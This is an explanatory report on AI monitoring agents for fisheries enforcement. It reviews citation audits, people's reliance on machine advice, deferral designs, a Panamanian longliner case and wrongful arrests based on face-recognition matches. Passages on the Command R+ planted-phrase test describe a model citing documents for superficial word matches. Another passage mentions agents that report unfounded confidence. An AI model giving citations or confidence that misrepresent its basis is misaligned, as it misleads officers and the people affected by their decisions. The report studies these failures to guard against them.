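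Revising an answer can also damage its citations. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), the research agent Sonar reviewed and rewrote its own reports, and 68 per cent of the new versions had no citations. An officer who asks a monitoring agent to shorten a briefing should check that the new version still has its links.

When several models share the work, auditors also need to find out which one made a mistake. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes doing this by sampling about 200 sentences from each agent in a research system and checking them separately. Ai2 could use a similar method if it goes ahead with its plan to give simple lookups to smaller models.

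### Testing whether the answer came from the source

Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents, actually derives its answers from the documents it cites. The model first answered questions using Wikipedia passages and cited them. The researchers then took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it without context to a different document, and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, it had probably matched words instead of using what the document said.

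The model cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases when the researchers chose the document at random. The rate was 57 per cent for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 per cent for documents it had cited for something else.

The paper's abstract presents this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57 per cent of citations, which overstates the result. The experiment measured how often planting a phrase in a document led the model to cite it, not how many ordinary citations were unfaithful. Some of those documents may also have supported the statement without the planted phrase. The test covered only one model, now more than two years old. It still shows that a model can cite a document for superficial reasons.

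Wallat and colleagues also suggest changing the relevant fact in a cited document to see whether the answer or the citation also changes. This would work well for a monitoring agent. A tester could change Estela's position to 20 kilometres outside the reserve in a copy of the database, then repeat the question. If the agent still placed the vessel inside and linked to the altered record, it must have taken its answer from elsewhere, perhaps from an earlier turn in the conversation. The command log provides another check, because an agent that ran no query can't have taken a new position from the database.

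### What document audits leave unknown about sensor records

In the audits above, a judge compares a sentence with text. The audits don't show how reliably a language model can judge whether a sensor record, such as a row of coordinates, a track or a radar image, supports a claim about fishing. The wording of the claim also matters more with sensor records, because an event record fully supports "a classifier labelled this movement as longlining" but gives only uncertain support to "the vessel was longlining".

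Many claims about vessels also depend on a complete set of results, and checking the cited links can't show whether any results are missing. If an agent wrote that seven vessels had entered a reserve, an audit that checked one link at a time would give the answer a perfect score even if the tool had dropped a page of results.

The published error rates could be too high for a monitoring agent, because software can copy a record's number straight into a link, which should prevent most invented citations and many wrong ones. They could also be too low, since counts and claims of absence are probably harder to support than the average sentence about medicine. Only an audit on vessel data would settle this, and Ai2 has published no citation error rates for Shippy.

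### References to live data that another person can repeat

A vessel database changes every few minutes, whereas a web page usually changes slowly enough for a reader to check it the next day. A reference to the database therefore has to let another person repeat the original search. The table lists what the reference should record, using an invented search for fishing in a reserve in Panama as an example.

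| What to record | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Fishing events from AIS, classifier version 3 | A colleague searches radar detections instead |
| Query and filters | Fishing events; count each vessel once | A colleague counts events instead of vessels |
| Boundary version | Official boundary, 2025 edition, full detail | A simplified shape leaves out vessels near the edge |
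| Time window and zone | 18:00 on 5 October to 06:00 on 6 October, UTC−5 | The search covers the wrong hours |
| Retrieval time | 07:10 on 6 October, UTC−5 | Nobody can tell which data had arrived |
| Later corrections | 8 October: one event relabelled as transit | A reader relies on a withdrawn event |

The time window and the retrieval time are easy to confuse. The window is the period the officer asked about, and the retrieval time is when the agent ran the search. Data about a single night can keep arriving for days, so two searches with the same window can give different results if they run at different times.

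The retrieval time is useful only if someone has kept the old data. A database can keep it by adding a new, timestamped version of a record at each change instead of overwriting the old one. A colleague can then rerun the search on the data as it stood at 07:10. If the database overwrites its records, the agent has to save the full result with the answer. It can also save a checksum, a short code that software calculates from the result. If a later search gives a different checksum, the result has changed.

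Even with a complete reference, a colleague with different account permissions could repeat the search exactly and get a shorter list. The reference should therefore name any private data the search used.

Shippy saves its results to a file, and Skylight's standards require it to state its dates and time zone and use official boundaries. None of the 15 standards specifically covers retrieval times or later corrections.

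### A map link that opens on newer data

Suppose the agent reports at 07:10 on 6 October that three vessels fished in the reserve overnight, and adds a map link. The link stores the area, dates and filters but not the results, so opening it reruns the search. By 8 October, delayed satellite messages have added two vessels, and an analyst has relabelled one of the original three as transit. A supervisor who opens the link then sees four vessels.

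The supervisor may conclude that the agent miscounted, although its answer matched the data at the time. If the agent had instead wrongly reported four vessels on 6 October, the updated map would appear to confirm its answer. A link that stored "last 12 hours" instead of fixed times would open on a different night.

If Shippy's map links work this way, Ai2 could add a second link to the saved result. The supervisor could then compare the original answer with the current data, and software could list the vessels that had appeared, disappeared or changed label.

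Researchers who study web search have a similar problem. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025, but collected the matching results pages on 10 and 11 April. Some of those pages may have changed by then, so the study did not necessarily analyse the links that users saw.

### How often readers open citations

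Chapekis and colleagues studied what people did after seeing an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above some search results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1 per cent of visits. The study counted clicks on no more than three sources per summary, so the true rate may be slightly higher. Most everyday searches also matter less than a patrol decision, so people making one may click on sources at a different rate.

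People seem to check citations somewhat more often in experiments, but still not much. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. Even with those instructions, the highest click rate, for ChatGPT, was only about 12 per cent. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

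People sound more careful when they describe their own habits. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US users of AI. About 95 per cent said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did.

Fisheries officers may check citations more often because mistakes have worse consequences for them, but none of these studies tested officers. If officers opened one link in ten at random, and 20 of every 100 links were wrong, they would open about two of those 20. A developer therefore can't count on users to find most citation errors.

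### Citations and trust in wrong answers

Readers who don't open a link may still trust an answer more because it has one. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers replaced the proper links with random ones from other people's questions.

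In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, citations raised participants' trust in answers even when the links were random, though random links raised it less than proper ones. Five links raised trust no more than one did. Participants hovered over a link, which revealed its address, in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with links. They trusted those answers less, but people who already had doubts may have been more likely to look. The experiment did not compare right answers with wrong ones, so it does not show how much irrelevant links raise trust in a false answer.

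Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, with a more encouraging result. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a model that was sometimes wrong. Clickable sources made them rely more on its right answers and less on its wrong ones, while explanations without sources made them rely more on both. Sources also made participants more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question, which could be a disadvantage when the source is wrong.

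The experiment by Warren and colleagues was much larger, with 5,151 people, but its sources were only icons in a screenshot. Each participant saw one answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. They rated wrong answers at 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy and right ones at 3.78, although the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Answers with source icons alone averaged 3.79, but the differences between the types of indicator were not statistically significant.

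These results are compatible if sources help mainly when readers can open them and find something that contradicts the answer. An icon has no text to read, and a random link is unrelated to the question. The experiment by Kim and colleagues used real pages as sources, and some of them could reveal a mistake.

A monitoring agent's link to an event record may not reveal a classifier's mistake, because the record contains the same mistake. The agent should also link to the vessel's track, where an officer might notice that a vessel labelled as fishing never slowed down, and to a satellite image if there is one.

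## Experiments with people who decide on machine advice

Few readers open the links in an AI's answer, so an officer may well decide on a patrol after reading only the agent's reply. Ai2 reserves that decision for people, and the officer is free to reject whatever Shippy reports but won't necessarily use that freedom. To study how people use it, researchers give them machine advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong and count how often they follow it.

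### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequate checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as sending a patrol after a vessel that the agent misidentified. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, such as never looking for a boat that doesn't broadcast.

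People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

To measure both faults, researchers ask each participant for an answer, show the advice and then ask for a final answer. Suppose an officer classifies 100 vessel tracks and gets 80 right. The agent then gives wrong advice on 10 of those 80 and right advice on 15 of the other 20. If the officer switches to the wrong answer on 2 of the 10, and keeps the wrong answer on 6 of the 15, then

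wrong advice followed = 2/10 = 20 per cent

right advice rejected = 6/15 = 40 per cent

The officer finishes with 80 − 2 + 9 = 87 right answers. The advice improved the total even though the officer made both kinds of mistake, so a better score with an agent does not prove that the user checks its advice.

Kahn and colleagues used this method with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its tail. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then suggested an answer. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong AI suggestion in 3.9 per cent and the public in 9.0 per cent. Among rounds with wrong advice, and after adjustment for differences between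 the groups, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Military training may explain the difference, but timing could also have contributed, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because the advice was correct in only about half the rounds, so participants would have had to reject nearly all the correct advice. The count seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice.

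### Professionals and wrong advice

In a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The applicants were volunteers who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or played a game that measured whether they repaid money. Each professional made 12 choices and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well.

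About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as much as the second group followed the fair model.

Neither group followed the advice closely. The professionals chose the applicant with the higher grade only about 55 per cent of the time, even when the grades differed by two points. Most of them would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

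The generic model still changed who was successful. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair model and became a preference for men when they used the generic one. A small influence on each choice can produce a consistent bias over many choices. If a fishing classifier mislabelled one country's fleet too often, officers could send more patrols to that fleet even if they rejected much of the classifier's advice.

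Experiments with doctors have given very different results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

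In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in only about 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, although there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. The pressure may have made the errors more severe.

The choice of participants probably explains some of this variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had little reason to care about the task. All four that did not find the bias used experts on tasks suited to their work. This is encouraging for fisheries officers, but the radiologists, who were also experts doing a familiar task, made many mistakes.

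### Deferred wildlife photographs

An agent that abstains gives people no wrong advice to follow. The usual calculations assume that people then decide as well as they would have without the machine. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from the Serengeti in Tanzania.

The photographs came from camera traps, which take a picture when something moves nearby. About seven in ten show no animal, because wind or heat set off the camera. A group of AI models gave each image x a score m(x) between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to show an animal. The system deferred, meaning that it passed the image to a person, if

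θ₁ ≤ m(x) ≤ θ₂

where the researchers chose the two limits so that it deferred about 1 per cent of images. Outside those limits, the system decided on its own.

They estimate that this would leave people about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000, and about 3 hours of work instead of 302. The 302 hours allow ten seconds for every image, but Bondi and colleagues say an easy image takes about one second. That would reduce the total without the system to roughly 33 hours, still far more than 3.

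In the experiment, 198 people recruited online each judged 80 images that the system had deferred. For each image, they saw one of four messages. The researchers picked the images so that the model was right about exactly half of them.

| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| The model deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

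The first two figures are from the paper, and the last two are calculated from the averages it reports. People did best when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people looked at the images.

The prediction did harm because people used it most when it was wrong. Compared with no message, seeing only the prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on images the model had misjudged and raised it by 5.1 points on images the model had judged correctly. People already agreed with the model on most of the images it got right, so there were few answers left for the prediction to improve. They were less sure about the images it got wrong, and unsure people were more likely to adopt the model's answer.

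All four accuracy figures are low, because the same images tend to confuse both people and models. In the project's ordinary data, individual volunteers were correct about 96 per cent of the time. A developer who expected a person to handle deferred cases with that accuracy would badly overestimate the system's performance.

The best message raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, or about 35 more correct answers in 1,000 deferred images. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti data also did better when told about the deferral, but the prediction affected them slightly differently. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks.

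### When the machine answers only part of the question

Four years later, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a disadvantage of deferral that the wildlife experiment could not have revealed. They gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can each cause the condition, alone or together, so the clinicians made three treatment decisions for every patient.

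Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the model was wrong about at least one disease. One group of clinicians saw all its predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones, but still saw the rest. The table covers only the decisions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

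| | No AI | Prediction shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The clinicians seem to have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that a deferral did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the diseases with a visible prediction came to mind more easily. Compared with working without AI, missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision software before, and by 13 points among the rest. The study was too small to establish that difference, and the experienced users also differed from the others in age and profession.

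A monitoring agent often has to give this kind of partial answer. It may list three broadcasting vessels in a reserve and abstain on vessels that don't broadcast. If officers react as the clinicians did, some will conclude that the reserve contains only three vessels. That inference from clinicians to officers is plausible, but the experiment didn't test people monitoring a map.

In a small pilot, *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) gave participants guidance from a language model with each deferred case. Every participant's accuracy improved, and the guidance helped even when the model's prediction was wrong. This seems to conflict with the wildlife experiment, in which the prediction did harm. The reason may be that guidance gives people something to check against the case, which a bare "no animal present" does not.

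Abstention can also change how people treat later advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions online. The AI advised one group every time but twice showed the other "No advice available". Both groups then received sound advice on the last two decisions.

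People who rated themselves as financially skilled accepted 53.3 per cent of this advice if they had seen the AI abstain and 38.2 per cent if they had not. Everyone else accepted 68.1 per cent with abstention and 73.4 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The skilled group also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained.

One weakness of the comparison is that, on two decisions, the AI that always advised recommended an alternative no better than what many participants had already chosen. This may have annoyed confident people, so the gain could come partly from sparing them pointless advice. A monitoring agent that stopped sending trivial alerts might have the same effect.

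### Designs meant to preserve judgement

An agency can ask officers to record their own view before they see the agent's. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested this with people reading X-ray images. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 points after wrong feedback. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. These losses are much smaller than those in the mammogram study. But the study compared each reader's first and final answers, so it doesn't show how much worse readers would have done if they had seen the feedback immediately. Recording a view first also requires reading every case in full, which takes up much of the time an agent saves.

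Hiding the advice until the user asks for it takes less effort but seems to achieve little. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found no overall difference between showing advice at once and showing it on request. People did slightly better seeing the advice at once when it was right, and somewhat better having to ask for it when it was wrong, but the latter difference was not statistically significant.

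People who can choose whether to consult an AI may do so for most questions. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people difficult questions about films, chosen so that the AI was usually wrong. In the first of five experiments, people without AI answered "I don't know" 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult it. In a later experiment, participants gained or lost ten cents per answer. Those who could consult the AI still did so for an average of 4.5 of the six questions. They answered "I don't know" 8 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for people without AI and 7 per cent for people who were shown the advice automatically.

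Much less is at stake in film trivia than on a patrol, but the result suggests that officers would not necessarily use a "not enough evidence" button if their screens had one.

Statements of uncertainty help only if people pay attention to them. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. The label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it could not make the cadets more accurate. An agent that reports unfounded confidence would mislead the users who pay most attention to those reports.

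Requiring officers to write down a reason might make them think, and it would leave a record. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) recommend a way for users to justify overriding the AI in their longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, but they did not test one. A rule that applied only to overrides could backfire. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An agency should therefore also require a reason for accepting the advice, at least in serious cases.

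None of these experiments measured the gain from a second reviewer. If two officers each overlooked one wrong reply in five, and their mistakes were independent, both would overlook only one in 25. Independence is unlikely, because some tracks are hard for everyone. The second officer may also defer to the first. In *Do as AI say*, doctors often failed to dismiss wrong advice, whether they thought it came from an AI or a person. The second officer should therefore record a view before seeing the first officer's, which roughly doubles the staff time.

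### A night shift with 120 alerts

None of the participants were fisheries officers, so applying these findings to a control room requires inference. Suppose one officer has 120 alerts in a ten-hour shift, or five minutes for each, and the agent is wrong about 12 of them. If the officer followed wrong advice as rarely as the West Point cadets, about one of the 12 errors would mislead them. Inexperienced mammogram readers gave wrong ratings on 80 per cent of the images with wrong suggestions. At that rate, the officer would get about ten of the 12 wrong, although the readers would have misjudged some of their images even without the suggestions. Because this range is so wide, the agency would have to measure how often its own officers follow wrong advice.

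Studying every track before reading the agent's view would take the officer six hours, at three minutes each. But perhaps ten of the alerts could lead to a boarding or to closing a case, and a first look at those would take half an hour. For these, the agent could show the positions and times immediately and hold back its fishing label until the officer had entered a provisional view. It is reasonable to guess that this would help, but the X-ray study lacked the comparison that would prove it.

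When the agent abstains on a question, the danger is that the officer forgets it. Suppose ten of these questions concern vessels that need a response. At the clinicians' rates, an officer working without an agent would miss about three, and one whose agent had abstained would miss about four. The software could keep each unanswered question on the officer's list, with the reason the agent abstained and the time of the next satellite pass, until someone closed it. This suggestion is based on the likely cause of the clinicians' mistakes, but their study did not test such a list.

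Cutting the number of alerts is harder to judge. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which frequent clinical alerts led doctors to accept fewer of them. They also cite a study of three radiology departments, two of which stopped using the AI's output. Fewer alerts should help the officer concentrate on each one. However, every suppressed alert could lead to an error of omission, which Kahn and colleagues could not measure. The agency would need to check a random sample of the suppressed alerts, perhaps during the day, when more people are on duty.

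### Years of routine use

The cadets typically took 12 minutes to complete their survey, and the wildlife volunteers took 20 to 30 minutes, so neither experiment could show whether people become careless after many good answers or lose the skill to read a track themselves.

The advice in these experiments is also wrong far more often than a good agent's should be. The suggestions were wrong for 30 per cent of the mammograms after the first ten, and the wildlife predictions were wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Users of a reliable agent might therefore be worse at catching its rare mistakes.

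Experience could also help, as it may have helped the clinicians who had used decision software before. But people learn from mistakes only if they find out about them, and an officer who ignores a vessel may never find out whether it was fishing illegally. Working habits matter too. In interviews after the hiring and lending experiment, professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. If an agency judged its officers by how many alerts they cleared, the officers might check fewer alerts, whatever the software required.

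Agencies could collect some of the missing evidence themselves. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians with deliberately wrong AI advice. A fisheries agency could train its officers the same way every few months, using recorded data so that the wrong advice doesn't send out a real patrol. Records of how officers handle mistakes in live use would accumulate slowly. If an agent made one mistake in 200 replies and an officer read 20 replies a shift, the officer would see about 20 mistakes in a year of 200 shifts. Several agencies would have to pool their records to tell whether officers were catching fewer mistakes than when they started.

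## Enforcement cases and the law on who decides

A fisheries officer's decision can lead to a boarding, a fine and an appeal, whereas an experiment ends when the participant gives a final answer. The best documented enforcement case involving Skylight took place in January 2025 in the Cordillera de Coiba, a protected area off Panama's Pacific coast. It predates Shippy, so it shows how authorities used the underlying data, not an agent's answers.

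### Longliners in the Cordillera de Coiba

Panama bans longlining (fishing with a line that carries hundreds or thousands of hooks) throughout the area. A sponsored article in Grist reports that tracking and satellite data revealed 14 longliners operating there over three months, and that this intelligence led to the largest illegal fishing seizure in the country's protected areas.

Government files differ from this account. The Environmental Advocacy Center of Panama (CIAM), a nonprofit, obtained them through freedom of information requests and shared them with reporters. According to Mongabay's *What happened to the vessels Panama busted in 2025 for fishing* (2026), the files cover 21 longliners, all Panamanian-owned, and the longest stay inside the area was six days. The authorities seized seven of the vessels but not the other 14, the same number as in Grist's account.

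Panamanian authorities noticed the first vessels on 10 January. The environment ministry then asked the Joint Analytical Cell for help, and the Cell used Skylight to find 16 vessels in one large satellite image taken on 17 January, according to Mongabay's *Panama conducts large illegal fishing bust in protected Pacific waters* (2025). Routine radar passes would probably have missed many of them because they were only 10.5 to 17.8 metres long.

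The Cell also found that some of the vessels were not broadcasting AIS. The international AIS requirement does not cover fishing boats this small, although Mongabay describes AIS as required under international law. The missing broadcasts were therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing. More usefully, aerial surveillance found that some boats had switched off their VMS trackers, which may have broken Panamanian rules.

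The monitoring centre of the Aquatic Resources Authority (ARAP), Panama's fisheries regulator, told the captains to leave, but they ignored the instruction. Staff at WildAid, a conservation group that works with the government, said earlier warnings had never led to enforcement. On 20 January the naval service sent 30 people in a multipurpose vessel and two interceptor boats. Citing officials, Panamá América's *Capturan varias embarcaciones involucradas en actividades de pesca ilegal en área protegida* reported that the naval service detained six vessels carrying thousands of pounds of fish.

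A week later, the environment ministry gave the same totals of 16 longliners detected and six taken into sanction proceedings (MiAMBIENTE, *El Comité de Gobernanza del Área Protegida Cordillera de Coiba*, 2025). The later files raise these to 21 and seven. A satellite image shows the vessels present at one moment, so a list covering several days could well be longer, but nobody has publicly explained the seventh seizure.

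ARAP then dropped its cases against all seven seized vessels and fined the owners of the 14 that had got away. Eduardo Carrasquilla, who heads ARAP, told Mongabay that several of the seized boats had no VMS, so the agency lacked the satellite data to show that they had fished. They also had no gear in the water when officers boarded them. CIAM replied that two of the seven did have VMS and that the law required the others to carry it. Carrasquilla cited another law that he said takes precedence.

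The environment ministry runs its own proceedings and has sanctioned 13 of the 21 vessels. In July 2026 those sanctions were still under appeal, so the ministry had not enforced them. Prosecutors opened criminal proceedings against everyone involved but have not disclosed the outcome.

### From a track to a fine

ARAP had to build its cases against the 14 vessels that nobody boarded largely from tracks. It asked for help from Global Fishing Watch, whose *From Detection to Deterrence* describes the work. Longliners often move slowly for long periods, which an inexperienced observer can misread. The analysts therefore examined the VMS data for each vessel's whole voyage to separate ordinary navigation from apparent fishing inside the area. ARAP's monitoring centre also compared its reports with landing declarations and logbooks where these existed.

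In several cases, the analysts found that a vessel had sailed below six knots on an irregular course. Panamanian law prohibits this inside the area, whether or not the crew is fishing. This breach was much easier to prove than fishing, because a track records speed and course directly.

| What the agency had to show | Evidence available | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Which vessel it was | VMS identity | A satellite image shows a hull without a name |
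| That it was inside the area | VMS positions | One vessel had 39 gaps in its signal while inside, and another had a gap of over nine hours |
| That it was fishing | Movement over the whole voyage, logbooks | Owners objected that there was no direct evidence of fishing |
| How much it caught there | Landing records | Some of the tuna may have come from other waters |

Fishers told local journalists that they had only been passing through. That is hard to believe for at least six of the 21 vessels, which stayed for more than five days. If the area were square, it would be about 260 kilometres across, and a boat travelling at six knots would cross it in roughly a day. The explanation is more plausible for the other vessels, which made shorter visits.

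On appeal, the owners disputed ARAP's reading of the VMS records and argued that the fines were disproportionate. ARAP reduced the fines in eight of the 14 cases, once to zero. Carrasquilla explained that the agency had based some fines on all the tuna a vessel landed, but then could not attribute the whole catch to the protected area. The largest remaining fine was $12,000, and eight vessels were fined $10,000, in a country where income per person was below $20,000 in 2024.

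An agent could easily have made ARAP's mistake. If asked how much a vessel caught on its January voyage, the agent could give the landed weight with a correct citation, and an official could use that figure to calculate a fine. The agent would also need to state which parts of the voyage took place outside the reserve.

Global Fishing Watch reports that tracking data show less illegal activity in the area a year later. The claim is plausible, but the organisation helped build the cases and it gives no counts. VMS data would also miss boats without VMS. Panama plans to make VMS compulsory for another 119 vessels, which would help test the claim.

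Boarding a vessel can provide evidence that vessel tracks don't contain. In another operation in the same area, officers seized more than 226 animals, including sharks, marlin and sailfish, from one of two boats. They also found 602 shark fins and a turtle, according to Día Día's *¡Los agarraron con más manos en la masa*. A boarding can also come too late, after the crew has taken in its gear, as happened with the seven vessels seized in January 2025.

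The amount of evidence an agency needs depends on what it wants to do. According to gCaptain, the US Treasury can put a ship on its sanctions list if it has reasonable cause to believe that the ship qualifies, but criminal prosecutors have to prove that someone wilfully evaded sanctions. In October 2025, satellite images showed the gas tanker CCH Gas beside a sanctioned ship off Malaysia while the tanker's AIS signal placed it elsewhere. Analysts considered this consistent with a transfer of sanctioned Russian gas. This evidence is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show what the crew knew. The article promotes the product of SynMax, the company that detected the tanker, but the difference between the legal standards doesn't depend on that product.

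### Face matches that police treated as proof

No published case yet involves an officer who relied on a monitoring agent's answer. The closest cases on record are arrests that began with a face recognition match. Face recognition systems compare a photograph with a stored collection and return the most similar faces. Unlike monitoring agents, they don't answer questions in ordinary language. Police rules often allow officers to use a match only as a lead.

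In August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* gives the fullest account of what followed. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran an image from the bank's cameras through a face recognition system, which returned a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile in another name. Kilmer concluded that Osorio was the suspect. According to the account, Osorio and the man at the bank had little in common except that both were Black and had facial hair.

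The police department's policy did not allow a face match to establish probable cause, the level of evidence US law requires for an arrest, without further investigation. Checking Osorio's whereabouts could have revealed that he lived in Nebraska and was at work there when the man presented the cheque. Kilmer's sworn complaint attributed the photograph only to "investigative tools". The complaint supported a warrant, and officers arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025. He spent 15 days in custody, and a grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May.

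A court and a grand jury both acted on the case before anyone established where Osorio had been. Either could have stopped it, but the complaint did not disclose that the identification came from software.

Osorio sued, and on 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports his ruling that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer the immunity that often protects officials from such suits. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. A ruling of this kind assumes the plaintiff's account is true, so the judge has not yet decided what happened.

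Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating bank thefts when a Clearview AI search matched a photograph from a false identity card to Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. Her lawsuit alleges that a Fargo detective obtained a warrant without corroborating the match. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports her allegation that checks would have cleared her by showing that she had no transactions or other records in North Dakota and that no witness at the banks had identified her.

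The neighbouring West Fargo department saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?*, which draws on Fox News. Lipps was arrested on 14 July 2025, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December. She says she lost her home and car in the meantime. The city admitted investigative errors in March 2026, but CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) reported in November that the police denied wrongdoing.

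If these allegations are accurate, the software gave both departments the same lead, but their officers used it differently. The complaint cites West Fargo and state policies that prohibit relying on a match alone. It is less clear whether Fargo police had such a rule.

A further check doesn't help much if it repeats the software's mistake. In Florida, a face search returned Robert Dillon as a 93 per cent match for a man who had tried to lure a child from a restaurant, and an employee then picked Dillon's photograph from a line-up. The employee's choice added little evidence, because the software had selected Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the video, and a witness could easily make the same error. Checks that did not depend on his face suggested he was not the man. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) reports that a search of number-plate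 records found no trace of his car near the restaurant, and that he lived some 300 miles away. The charges have been dropped, and Dillon is suing the agencies involved.

Courts do not always side with people who were wrongly arrested. Porcha Woodruff, who was also arrested after a face match, sued a Detroit detective, but a federal court ended her suit without a trial in August 2025 (*Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). Osorio's ruling is therefore an important early decision but not a settled rule for every US court.

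### What carries over to vessels

Information could be lost just as easily with a monitoring agent as it was in Osorio's case. Shippy might write that a classifier labelled a vessel's movement as fishing. An officer could shorten this to "satellite data show the vessel fishing" in a report to a prosecutor, who would have no reason to ask about the classifier. A developer could reduce the risk by including the source and its main limitation in any text that users copy or export, so that an officer could only remove them deliberately.

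The problem with Dillon's line-up can also arise at sea. If a classifier mistakes slow transit for longlining, a second analyst looking only at the same track may agree for the same reason. A logbook, a port record or a photograph of the deck would be a better check, because the vessel's speed does not determine what they contain.

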